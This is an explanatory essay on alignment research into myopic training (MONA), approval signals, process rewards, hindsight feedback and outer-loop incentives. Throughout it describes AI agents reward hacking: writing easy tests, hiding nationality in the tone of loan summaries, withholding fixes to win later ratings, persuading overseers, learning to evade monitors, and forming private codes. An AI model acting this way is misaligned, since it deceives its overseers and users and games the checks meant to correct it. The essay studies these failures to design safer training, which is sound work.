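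Farquhar and colleagues' case for MONA therefore explicitly assumes that single actions are easier to evaluate than long sequences and that single-step hacks are usually less dangerous. A single action gives the agent fewer ways to interfere with its evaluation. A long sequence can also lead, through steps that each look only slightly odd, to situations no human has seen before, where an overseer has little to rely on except the reward signal. Both assumptions become doubtful if a single step is long or powerful enough.

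The overseer is another weak point, since the agent still gains by making its present action look good. If the agent explains its plan before the overseer scores it, the overseer has more information, but the agent also has more room to mislead. A commenter on the researchers' post asked whether an agent that uses a computer would learn to please its judges without getting anything done. Someone replied with the example of booking a restaurant, where a careless overseer might approve of a click on "Menu" when the agent should have clicked "Book". The overseer can see what has happened so far and should then approve of going back and clicking the right link, so the agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless.

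This answer covers careless mistakes better than consistent ones. An overseer who always falls for confident explanations will reward them at every step, even after seeing the history. Lindner made a similar distinction when Filan asked about the gridworld. He called random noise fairly benign but thought systematic bias could be worse, particularly if it favoured the first moves of a hack. He expects this to be rare, because such moves tend to look strange to people, and hopes research on the biases of human raters in RLHF will help settle the question.

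Another comment on the post proposes a way to help the overseer when a model reasons over many steps. A human would compare two possible next steps while AI systems argued for each, and would mark down any step that the human could not follow, even a correct one. Several small, intelligible steps would then score better than one brilliant but unintelligible step. Nobody had tested this proposal when it appeared, and its value depends on whether the AI systems inform the human or merely persuade them.

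Even perfect optimisation of the MONA objective would not rule out multi-step hacks, because the action that seems best to the overseer at each step might happen to lead to one. The model might also not be myopic, despite its myopic objective.

### How long should a step be?

Lindner told Filan that developers should choose the largest step in which the model could neither cause a catastrophe nor set up a plan that people could not reverse. For example, they might stop a research agent after an hour and ask whether its approach is promising, instead of letting it work for a day and judging its results. A longer step gives the agent more freedom to find a good method but gives the overseer more to check. Developers would have to analyse how much harm the model could do in a given time and test how accurately their overseers judge work of that length. Better tools for overseers would therefore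 allow longer steps.

Developers can also keep the step short and lengthen the horizon. Farquhar and colleagues call this $M$-step myopia. An action gets credit for the task rewards of $M$ steps, and approval takes over from there. If MONA is the case $M = 1$, as in the gridworld, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M-1}, a_{i+M-1})\Big]$$

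In the paper's preprint, the sum runs to $i + M$ and the approval comes one step later. That formula adds up $M + 1$ rewards, so it does not reduce to MONA at $M = 1$. The indices above follow the experiments instead.

Unlike a discount factor, a cut-off can exclude distant rewards entirely. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away still counts for about 0.1% of its value, so a large enough reward can influence the present action. With a cut-off of $M = 3$, a reward that far away counts for nothing, while rewards within the window can keep their full weight.

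Unless $M = 1$, a reward that an action gets no credit for can still influence that action indirectly. With $M = 2$, the first action gets credit for the second reward, which depends on how the agent acts at the second step. The second action gets credit for the third reward, so the third reward shapes the second action and, through it, the return that the first action receives. Farquhar and colleagues expect this indirect influence to be less harmful than optimising for the third reward outright, but they find its effects hard to predict.

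Nor does a longer horizon always give a better result. Farquhar and colleagues construct a choice between two paths whose totals are 91 and −91. Lindner recalled rewards for Filan that produce those totals:

| Path | Rewards in order | Sum over 1 step | Sum over 2 steps | Sum over 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | +1, −10, +100 | 1 | −9 | 91 |
| Lower | −1, +10, −100 | −1 | 9 | −91 |

An agent with a horizon of one takes the upper path, which happens to be the best in the long run. With a horizon of two, it switches to the lower path, and with a horizon of three it switches back. An agent can also start on a long hack by chance, if the first moves of the hack give high reward within its horizon. For this reason, the researchers could not prove that a given horizon rules out every longer hack. Lindner said that they found no set of assumptions they were happy with that would give such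 a guarantee. They argue instead that an agent is much less likely to find a long hack by chance than through optimisation.

### The price of short sight

An agent trained with MONA will usually look worse than one trained on the full return, because only the full-return agent is trained to maximise the score that developers measure. In the coding experiment, the MONA agent scored lower but wrote better programs. Developers without held-out tests would have seen only the lower score, and might well have chosen the agent that wrote easy tests.

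Myopic training can also make a model less capable. The standard example is Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Leading players at first took the move for a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo such a move, because a human overseer would not have foreseen its value and so would not have approved it.

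In Go, a winning strategy is good even if nobody understands it, because the rules define winning perfectly. When the reward is an imperfect measure of what people want, a high-scoring strategy that nobody understands may be a discovery or a hack, and the overseer cannot tell which. Training with MONA means giving up both, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how much people would gain from the discoveries and lose from the hacks.

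Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example of Move 37 understated what MONA could do. Lee thought hard about the move, and the commentators found it unusual but not foolish. A top professional might have given it a high value, even if an amateur would not. Some opening moves that programs have discovered are better examples, because people see the point only after playing out about ten further moves. But a typical game lasts around 200 moves, so even then it would often be enough to look a modest number of moves ahead. Lindner agreed that MONA would miss some exceptional moves, but still expected it to play much better than humans, because people are better at recognising a good move than at inventing one.

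A theorem in the MONA paper supports a modest version of this claim. Suppose that the approval equals the reward that a human expert, following policy π, would go on to collect after the agent's action. MONA then picks the action with the highest $Q_\pi(s, a)$, the expected total if the agent takes action $a$ now and the expert takes over. This is at least as good as letting the expert choose the action too:

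$$\max_a Q_\pi(s, a) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

The agent makes such a choice at every step, so by the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, it will collect at least as much reward overall as the expert. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would only match them. If the approval instead reflected the value of the best possible policy, MONA would do as well as full-return RL. These results assume perfect optimisation and exact approval, and they concern the measured reward, which may differ from what people want. They also don't show how much more reward than the expert the agent would collect.

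Filan suggested measuring this by training a Go program with MONA, using an existing program that plays like a strong amateur to give the approval, and seeing how much stronger the new program becomes. Go is useful here because nobody disputes who won. Lindner liked the idea. His optimism comes from supervising research, where he often recognises an excellent proposal that he would never have thought of. He believes MONA could produce systems able to automate alignment research, but he calls such predictions very hard to make. An agent that writes good proposals might still struggle to carry them out.

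Approval also takes a lot of resources. MONA needs less computation to pass credit backwards through an episode, but Lindner suspects that judging every step uses more resources than this saves. In some of the experiments, however, MONA reinforced good first steps early, and the agent then spent more of its training continuing from them. It is unknown whether the method needs more or less data overall.

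Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. Those agents were weak and people used them for low-stakes tasks, so developers could watch for reward hacking and correct the reward. The researchers advised better monitoring first, but warned that if developers use a monitor's verdict as a reward in full-return training, the agent may learn to evade the monitor instead of giving up the behaviour. In their hypothetical example, an agent that earns money through a computer discovers extortion by email. A simple scanner would probably catch the emails, but an agent trained against the scanner might learn to disguise them.

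The case for waiting has weakened since then. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were capable and did harm. Developers can no longer assume that a reward hack will be small enough to correct afterwards, though we can't conclude that MONA would have prevented the attack.

As Lindner told Filan, RLHF is "kind of MONA already", because it usually trains a model on single responses. If developers applied the same approach to agents, early actions would no longer get credit for later success. Published research has mostly favoured giving them that credit, but it is an unreliable guide to whether any of the largest developers have limited the horizon for their own agents.

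## Do objectives that anticipate future performance bring the incentives back?

Objectives that anticipate future performance can bring the incentives back, even when training credits each action only with its own score. If that score includes an estimate of later rewards, the incentives return to the extent that the estimate tracks the action's actual effects, including those the overseer would not endorse.

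### A value function inside the reward

Suppose developers score each action as soon as the model has taken it, and add to its reward an estimate $V$ of the rewards still to come:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

Training credits the action with $\tilde r_t$ and nothing else, so the optimisation horizon is one. But suppose the estimate is accurate, so that it matches the value function $V^\pi$ of the present policy π. The added term then equals the expected value of the later rewards that full-return RL would have counted:

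$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k > t} \gamma^{\,k-t}\, r_k \,\Big|\, s_{t+1}\Big] = \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$$

Putting the estimate in place of the later rewards in the full-return formula gives

$$g_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - b_t\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big]$$

This is also the update for one-step training on $\tilde r_t$, so on average the two methods push the weights in the same direction. The estimate only removes some noise, because it does not depend on luck in a particular episode. Actor-critic methods, a large family of algorithms, use value functions for this reason.

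The standard policy-improvement step takes the action with the highest $r + \gamma V^\pi(s')$ in every state, where $s'$ is the next state, and produces a policy at least as good as π. If developers keep the estimate fixed, the agent improves on π by only one such step. If they estimate the new policy's values and repeat the step, in a problem with finitely many states and actions they eventually reach the policy with the highest return over the whole episode. That policy may include a reward hack of any length, even though each update used only a one-step lookahead.

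In the spreadsheet example, the assistant can give a full answer or withhold a fault, and its one-step score depends on who or what estimates the next turn (with γ = 1):

| Estimate of the next turn | Full answer | Withholding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Learned value function | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 1.0 = 1.6 |
| Overseer who sees little use in a partial repair | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 |
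| The same overseer after some persuasion | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |

A value function trained on such conversations learns that users give high marks on the turn after a partial repair, even if it has no concept of a hidden fault. Its estimates are correct, and they make withholding the better choice again. If an overseer thinks the partial repair is worth only 0.2, the full answer scores much higher. But if the assistant describes the partial repair as a careful first stage and persuades the overseer that it is worth more than 0.7, withholding scores higher.

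The value function rewards withholding because it really does lead to a delighted user, whereas the persuaded overseer rewards it because the assistant has misled them, whatever happens on the next turn. Showing the overseer what happens next might prevent the persuasion, but if the overseer then simply adds the user's next mark to the score, the assistant is again rewarded for withholding.

The theorem in the MONA paper that rules out control incentives on later rewards applies whether approval comes from a careful overseer or a learned value function. In the paper's diagram, approval depends only on the state that the action directly affects, and this is also true of a value function fitted to earlier conversations. No arrow runs from the next turn's reward to the present score, so under the theorem there is no control incentive on that reward. Training still favours the action that raises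 it, because the value function's estimate was shaped by similar rewards in earlier conversations. Whether the short horizon is a safeguard therefore depends on where the approval comes from.

### Six ways to build approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The main difference between them is how much the approval depends on what the agent's action leads to:

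| How the overseer arrives at the approval | What it could wrongly reward |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | Actions that mislead the overseer |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Actions that mislead the overseer |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | Also hacks that the predictor foresees but does not report |
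| Finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and uses the reward obtained | Hacks that the overseer completes without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real and calculates credit as full-return RL would | Any hack that full-return RL would reward |

When overseers make the forecast themselves, they approve an action only if they can see why it would help. In the main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used forecasts that assume the agent will continue the task.

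A stronger predictor would allow the agent to learn plans that the overseer could not follow alone. But traders in a prediction market try to forecast the reward, and they have no reason to exclude reward earned through a hack. In the loan experiment, deciding by nationality earned more reward than deciding by cash flow. Farquhar and colleagues point out that traders might notice a hint of nationality in a summary, expect a high reward and bid up the price. The overseer would then approve of the summary without learning why the price was high. Forbidding the use of observed outcomes would not exclude this hack, because the approval comes before anyone has observed what the action led to. The market's forecast brings the incentive back because it accurately predicts reward from behaviour the overseer would not endorse.

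Overseers who finish the task themselves would not knowingly complete a hack, but they can do so by accident. In the spreadsheet example, suppose the assistant withholds the fix for one fault and hands the conversation to an honest overseer. The user returns with the remaining problem, the overseer fixes it, and the delighted user gives an approval of 1.0. The overseer has done nothing wrong, but the score is credited to the assistant's partial repair, so the assistant learns to withhold fixes.

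This also shows a weakness in the theorem that MONA does at least as well as an expert when the approval equals the reward the expert would go on to collect. An expert who always gives the full answer collects 1.3. An agent trained on this approval withholds the fault, fixes it on the next turn and collects 1.6. The theorem allows this result, but the extra reward comes entirely from reward hacking.

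If the agent finishes the task in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as under full-return RL. An imperfect simulator gives some protection, because it cannot reward the agent for exploiting real-world features that it leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues consider this better than nothing, but say that developers could just as well use full-return RL in the simulator. They expect approval that depends more on outcomes to generally bring higher measured reward and less safety, and leave others to find the best balance in realistic settings.

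### A hack that needs no accomplice

Farquhar and colleagues tested one of the riskier constructions on the loan applications. A model with fixed weights read each summary and accepted or rejected the applicant, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. The agent still trained with a horizon of one, but it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed model's decisions followed the tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the decisions got much worse. This did not happen when a language model had approved the summaries by judging the text alone.

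An example from the full-return agent shows how tone can do this. An applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. The agent's summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low when the application said she was Welsh, but emphasised that she had very little disposable income when it was changed to say she was English. Neither summary mentioned nationality, but a reader who knew of no code would be more inclined to accept the Welsh applicant.

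Freezing the decision-maker does remove one danger, because the agent can no longer agree on a private code with its later self. To see how much the original hack had relied on such coordination, the researchers gave the trained agents' summaries to a frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared its reward with what the agent got by making the decision itself:

$$\text{learned decision advantage} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{frozen}}}{R_{\text{agent}}}$$

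For the MONA agent the figure was about 50%, because it wrote neutral summaries and learned to make better decisions from them. For the full-return agent the figure was low early in training, so a model with no special training could respond to the slanted summaries almost as well as the agent. It later rose to about MONA's level. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the full-return agent first learned a hack that needed little coordination, which they call "single-step", and later a better one in which it had learned to decode, at the second step, what it wrote at the first.

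In the camera gridworld, approval based on future reward gave no credit for blocking the camera, because it was calculated on the assumption that the agent's successor would push in only one box. The loan agent's hack, by contrast, didn't need a cooperating successor, because the frozen reader completed it by reacting to the tone of the text.

An estimate of later reward therefore depends on who is expected to act next. If the next actor is trustworthy, the estimate leaves out the benefits of hacks that the actor would have to knowingly help with. It still includes the benefits of hacks that an honest actor would complete by accident, such as the loan summaries or the half-repaired spreadsheet.

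### An overseer learned from examples

Exact approval is available only in toy problems, so practical versions of MONA would need a learned overseer. Heath (2026), an independent researcher, began to test one in the camera gridworld in a March preprint, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict the probability that the agent will behave as intended and the other to predict the probability that it will hack. The approval for a move is the first probability minus the second.

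| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full-return RL | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Only the bottom row comes from Heath's own training. The figures for full-return RL and exact approval come from data that the original researchers released, so they confirm the reported results but are not an independent replication of the training. Heath did rerun the version of the experiment that calculates the best actions directly.

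The 0% for learned approval is weak evidence of safety. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Its overseer had learned from 512 examples, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. The agent usually failed even at the intended task, and hacking in this gridworld takes more skill. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Full-return RL trained just as briefly would be a fair comparison, and it might not have had time to discover the hack either.

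A longer run could show whether an imperfect overseer can teach the task, but it would not settle whether more accurate estimates bring the hack back. Heath's overseer learned to recognise hacking and subtracts it from the approval, so making it more accurate should discourage the hack. But developers cannot label hacks they haven't noticed, and an overseer trained only to predict reward would count those hacks as successes. Heath proposes to test approval from completed episodes next, which would address the question more directly.

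### Scoring a step by the answers it leads to

Developers already use estimates of future success to train models on mathematics. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) scores each step of a solution without human labels. From a given step, a model writes several completions, and the score depends on how many of them reach the right answer. With $K$ completions, one such estimate is

$$\hat q(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\text{completion } k \text{ reaches the right answer}]$$

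If six of eight completions succeed, the step scores 0.75. Apart from sampling error, this score is the step's value under the policy that generated the completions, with γ = 1 and a single reward at the end.

The practical argument for this approach is that it scores every step without the expense of human checkers. *Math-Shepherd* reports that its automatic scores correlate strongly with human annotations and are effective both for choosing between solutions and for reinforcement learning.

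*Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that a step should earn the change it makes to the chance of success, not the chance itself. A step that raises the chance from 40% to 55% earns 0.15. The estimate uses a separate policy μ, called the prover, to complete the solution:

$$A^\mu(s_t, a_t) = Q^\mu(s_t, a_t) - V^\mu(s_t)$$

Here $Q^\mu$ is the chance of success after the step, and $V^\mu$ is the chance before it. If a model chooses each step to maximise this difference, it carries out a policy-improvement step on the prover. If training instead adds up the differences over a whole solution, everything cancels except the final result and the chance of success at the start:

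$$\sum_t A^\mu(s_t, a_t) = \mathbf{1}[\text{right answer}] - V^\mu(s_0)$$

The starting chance depends only on the question, so maximising the sum is the same as maximising the share of right answers.

In searches among candidate solutions, verifiers trained to predict this progress were more than 8% more accurate than verifiers that judge only the final answer, and used computation 1.5 to 5 times more efficiently. These figures come from searches that a model runs while answering a question. They show that the estimates are informative, but not what incentives a model would acquire from training on those estimates.

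In mathematics those incentives are probably narrow, because a step changes only the text that later steps build on, not the answer key. A score based on completions can still reward a mistaken step, since such a step sometimes leads to the right answer. *DuaShepherd* (2025) treats these scores as measures of a step's potential, and the human labels in PRM800K, an earlier OpenAI dataset, as measures of its correctness. It combines a reward for each and reports better results than comparable methods on two mathematics benchmarks.

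The same method is riskier for an agent that can change how developers judge its work. Suppose a coding agent weakens a test before it starts on the program. More of the completions from that point will pass, even if all of them are honest attempts, so the step of weakening the test gets a high score. Farquhar and colleagues list the method behind *Math-Shepherd* among those that MONA's approval must not use, because it depends on observing the consequences of the agent's actions. The AgentPRM method from Zhang's survey, which credits each turn with the rise in predicted reward, has the same weakness if its predictions are accurate.

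### Letting raters see what happened

Leaving out real consequences has its own cost, because a rater who cannot see them has to guess, and the model can influence the guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose showing raters a simulated outcome before they give feedback. They write the value of a conversation in two ways:

$$\overrightarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}\big[EU(s, z)\big], \qquad \overleftarrow{V}(z) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P^W}\big[EU(s, z)\big]$$

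Here $z$ is the person's state of mind after the conversation, and $EU(s, z)$ is how well things will go for a person in that state of mind if the world is in state $s$. In the foresight formula (left), $s$ comes from the person's beliefs, so the assistant can raise the score by making the person too optimistic. In the hindsight formula (right), $s$ comes from a separate model of the world that does not take the conversation as input, so the assistant cannot bias that model in its own favour, even if the model is wrong.

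Liang and colleagues tested the method on assistants that give advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the user has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has to ask the assistant about each product. The true utility is 0 if the user buys nothing, −1 if the product they buy lacks the required feature, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Another language model played the users and provided the preferences used to train the assistants. As assistants were trained on ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose but true utility fell below zero. One of these assistants claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while an assistant trained with hindsight correctly said that none of the options had it.

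The researchers then had 200 people use assistants based on Llama-3-8B, with half of them assigned to each training method:

| Average result | Immediate feedback | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

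People's first impressions of the two assistants were almost the same, but they did much better with the one trained on hindsight. Both methods score one interaction at a time, so the improvement came from what the raters knew, not from a longer horizon. This is strong evidence that a one-step objective can benefit from information about consequences, at least when the outcome depends on a single purchase and anyone can check whether the product meets the requirement.

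The right-hand formula still contains $z$, because the conversation affects what the person does next. The assistant therefore has an incentive to change people's decisions in whatever way leads to a good rating afterwards. For a shopping assistant, influencing decisions this way is the purpose of the advice. In the spreadsheet example, raters will mark the assistant down for withholding if the simulation reveals that it left a fault in place, but they will mark it up if they see only a user who comes back and is delighted with the next repair.

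Farquhar and colleagues object to hindsight on these grounds and cite the frozen-model experiment as an example of how it can fail. They regard the problem *RLHS* addresses as single-step reward hacking, and would rather solve it by giving overseers better tools while keeping approval based on foresight. Their argument is about future systems much more capable than people, whose successful strategies may be too hard to understand even with hindsight. The shopping assistants were far weaker than that, so Liang and colleagues' results do not contradict the argument.

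Hindsight also fails if the outcome changes the rater, as conspiracy theories changed Bob. A separate rater who learned the facts of Bob's case without going through the same experience could still apply Bob's original standards.

*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to whole conversations. After each response, a simulator produces possible continuations, and the response earns the average score of the resulting conversations. With $t_{1:j}$ for the conversation up to and including response $j$, $t^f_j$ for a simulated continuation and $g$ for the user's goal, this multiturn-aware reward has the form

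$$\mathrm{MR}_j = \mathbb{E}_{t^f_j \sim P(\cdot \mid t_{1:j})}\Big[R^*\big(t_{1:j},\, t^f_j \mid g\big)\Big]$$

Its developers describe this as estimating the causal effect of a response on the rest of the conversation. It would teach an assistant to ask what sort of tap is dripping, even if the question slightly annoys the user, and it does not require a rater to foresee how the answer will help.

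The reward includes every effect that the simulator reproduces and the conversation score counts. If the score depends on how pleased the simulated user is at each turn, the assistant will score higher by withholding a fault. If it depends on whether both faults are fixed and drops with each extra turn, the full answer will score higher. Because the simulator is separate from the real user, the assistant gains only from weaknesses that the simulated users have, but a habit that exploits those may also work on real people.

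An accurate forecast need not bring the incentive back if the overseer uses it to inform their judgement rather than as the score. An overseer can foresee that withholding the full answer will earn a 1.0 on the next turn and still give it an approval of only 0.2, because the full answer would have been better for the user. Rollout-labelled rewards and learned value functions use the predicted success itself as the score, which leaves no room for this judgement. Raters who see a simulated outcome can use such judgement only if they understand how the outcome came about.

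### Rewarding reasoning for predicting fixed text

A model can also get credit for later results without gaining any incentive to influence the world. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained models to write reasoning that helps to predict an answer already in the dataset. The model reads a question and writes its reasoning, then has to predict the answer from the reasoning alone, without seeing the question again. The reward compares this prediction with one from the original model, using reasoning that the original model wrote:

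$$R_\theta = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}')$$

For example, if the trained model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.1, the reward is $\ln 5$, or about 1.61.

Training raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 19.6% to 57.1%. A version that could still see the question while answering got 63.3%. On long additions, accuracy rose from 1% to 98%. Before training, the model listed all the numbers and guessed their sum, but afterwards it added them one at a time. The reward thus taught it to write text that was useful later.

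Unlike the probabilities in ordinary pretraining, this reasoning does affect a later score, because the model reads it before predicting the answer. But it does not affect the answer. In the general version of the method, the model reads a sequence of texts and updates its reasoning after each one, and the reward adds up its accuracy over the whole sequence. The texts all come from the dataset, whatever the model writes:

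$$x_{t+1} \sim P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

The model therefore has an incentive to control its own later predictions, but no incentive to control the author or any reader. This holds even if the horizon is as long as the document because, as with multi-token prediction, someone has already written the text.

The remaining incentive could still lead the model to develop a private code that encodes the answer in odd wording, because training changes the model both as writer and as reader. Viteri and colleagues argue that the penalty for drifting from the original model, together with the way neural networks tend to learn, makes ordinary language easier to discover than such a code. To check, they gave reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B to other models. It also helped Mistral, Phi and even GPT-2 predict the answers, and GPT-2 could hardly have deciphered a sophisticated code.

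This check has the same limitation as using a frozen decision-maker for the loan summaries. If an unfamiliar reader benefits from the text, the text does not depend on a private code, but it could still be slanted in a way that influences any reader, as the loan summaries were. When a mathematics problem has a fixed answer, slanted reasoning does little harm, because at most it leads to the right answer by a route that a person would not accept.

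The safety of this objective depends on the target staying fixed. Suppose developers used the same reward to train a chat model, but replaced the answer in the dataset with the user's next message. That message would depend on what the model had just written, so the model could earn more reward either by understanding people better or by steering them towards replies that are easy to predict, such as a plain "yes".

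## Can the wider training process reward influence on the future when the objective does not?

The wider training process can reward influence on the future even when the objective is myopic. Developers often compare several versions of a model, keep the best, and train again on data that earlier versions helped produce. In experiments with toy learners, an outer loop like this favoured actions that the objective itself discouraged. There seems to be no similar published experiment with language models.

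Krueger and colleagues use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for a change a learner causes in the data it will later meet. The recommender that drives away unpredictable users causes one, and so does a recommender that changes what its readers like to click. Such shifts can be harmless or even useful. A system that warns drivers of collisions, for example, changes its own data by preventing the crashes it predicts. The shifts become a problem when they improve the learner's score in a way its designers did not intend.

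### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

To find out which learners exploit such shifts, Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments, which they call unit tests. In one, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting gives the agent 1/2 more reward now, whatever it did last round. But cooperating adds 1 to its next reward, so an agent that always defects gets −1/2 a round and one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperating therefore gives a higher discounted return if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0 the agent should always defect. Defecting passes this test, because cooperating means giving up reward now for more reward later.

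In the other test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best predictions are zero. However, if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A learner fails the test if it makes such predictions, which add about 0.25 to its expected squared error now but make the next round easier.

Plain learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the 20% with the worst latest scores with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. The rewards and the myopic updates stayed the same, but the agents often learned to cooperate. This happened more often with large populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative agent,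 and with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

### How the outer loop gets around a short horizon

This happens partly because the outer loop scores agents over a longer time. By the end of an interval, an agent's earlier actions have affected its reward, so agents that happened to cooperate tend to earn more. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that adjusted the agent to increase its total reward over the interval. The agents cooperated when the interval was longer than one round, but not when it was a single round.

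Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with an interval of one round. A single reward still contains information about the past, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. Krueger and colleagues give the example of five agents that all cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop replaces one of them with a copy of it. In the next round, the original defector's earlier defection lowers its reward to −1/2, while its copy earns 1/2 for the last time. If we continue the example, both defectors then earn −1/2, the cooperators have the best scores again, and the outer loop soon replaces the defectors.

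A learner can exploit this correlation without any outer loop. Krueger and colleagues tested Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. At γ = 0, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating if each action followed cooperation and defection equally often. But the agent tends to repeat its last action, so it mostly observes the rewards for cooperating after cooperating and defecting after defecting. Whenever the estimate for defecting becomes higher, the agent switches to defecting, receives 1/2 once and then −1/2 repeatedly until the estimate for cooperating is higher again.

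In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues show in detail, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In all, 10 of 30 runs failed in this way. But Krueger and colleagues had to start the agent with an artificial memory of receiving a reward of −1/2 for defecting, and treat its first round as if it had just cooperated. Without a special start like this, the agent always learned to defect.

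### Swapping environments

To remove these incentives, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*. They give each learner its own copy of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each round. A learner that cooperates then raises a rival's score instead of its own. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain learners and stopped it entirely in Q-learning. The main exception was a population of ten with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

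Context swapping did not work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing readers a type of article makes them more interested in it, and readers who like the top article become more likely to return. Krueger and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict clicks and used population-based training to copy the most accurate ones. Accuracy improved faster than with ordinary training, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Population-based training caused this extra change only once accuracy was above about 60%, and caused less change than ordinary training below that, apparently because only fairly good predictors could benefit from changing their readers.

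Swapping did not noticeably reduce these changes, and it slowed learning when there was no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues think the method does not suit this environment because the copies diverge, so the best predictions for one set of readers may be wrong for another.

None of these learners is a language model. The agent in the dilemma has a single adjustable parameter, and the recommender's simulated readers change because the researchers programmed them to. The experiments show that setting γ to 0 does not guarantee myopic behaviour, but they don't measure how strong the effect would be in a system with billions of parameters that developers select only occasionally.

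### Settling on a forecast and steering towards one

Retraining is another kind of outer loop, but it can change the world without rewarding the model for doing so. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that influence what they predict, such as a credit score that leads a bank to charge a higher interest rate, which makes the customer more likely to default. In their simplest example, a model forecasts the flip of a biased coin from a feature $x$, which is either +1 or −1. The forecast probability of heads is $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the real probability is

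$$\Pr(\text{heads}) = \tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$$

Here μ is the coin's own bias, and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects it. Each round of retraining fits the model to the coin as it behaved under the last forecast:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2. Starting from 0, θ goes to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. At that value, when $x$ is +1, the model forecasts heads with probability 75%, and the coin lands heads 75% of the time. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes it.

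A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest loss once we count its own effect on the coin. Here its θ is μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.33. It forecasts heads with probability 83%, although the coin lands heads only 77% of the time. The forecast is further from the coin's true probability, but the expected squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because the coin has become easier to predict.

Both models influence the coin, which would land heads 70% of the time if the model always forecast 50%. But only the optimal model is steering, because it gives up accuracy to make the coin more biased, whereas retraining never rewarded the stable model for doing so. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) finds that convergence to stability is common, and proves it for a broad class of algorithms that learn from a stream of data. However, *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021)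 shows that stable models can be arbitrarily far from optimal, and in one example retraining converges to the model with the highest loss.

Whether a training method settles or steers depends on how it calculates the update. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, compare two possibilities. Let $S$ be the score for a forecast $p$, and let $f(p)$ be the probabilities of the outcomes once people have seen that forecast:

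$$\nabla_p S(p, q)\Big|_{q = f(p)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \nabla_p\, S(p, f(p))$$

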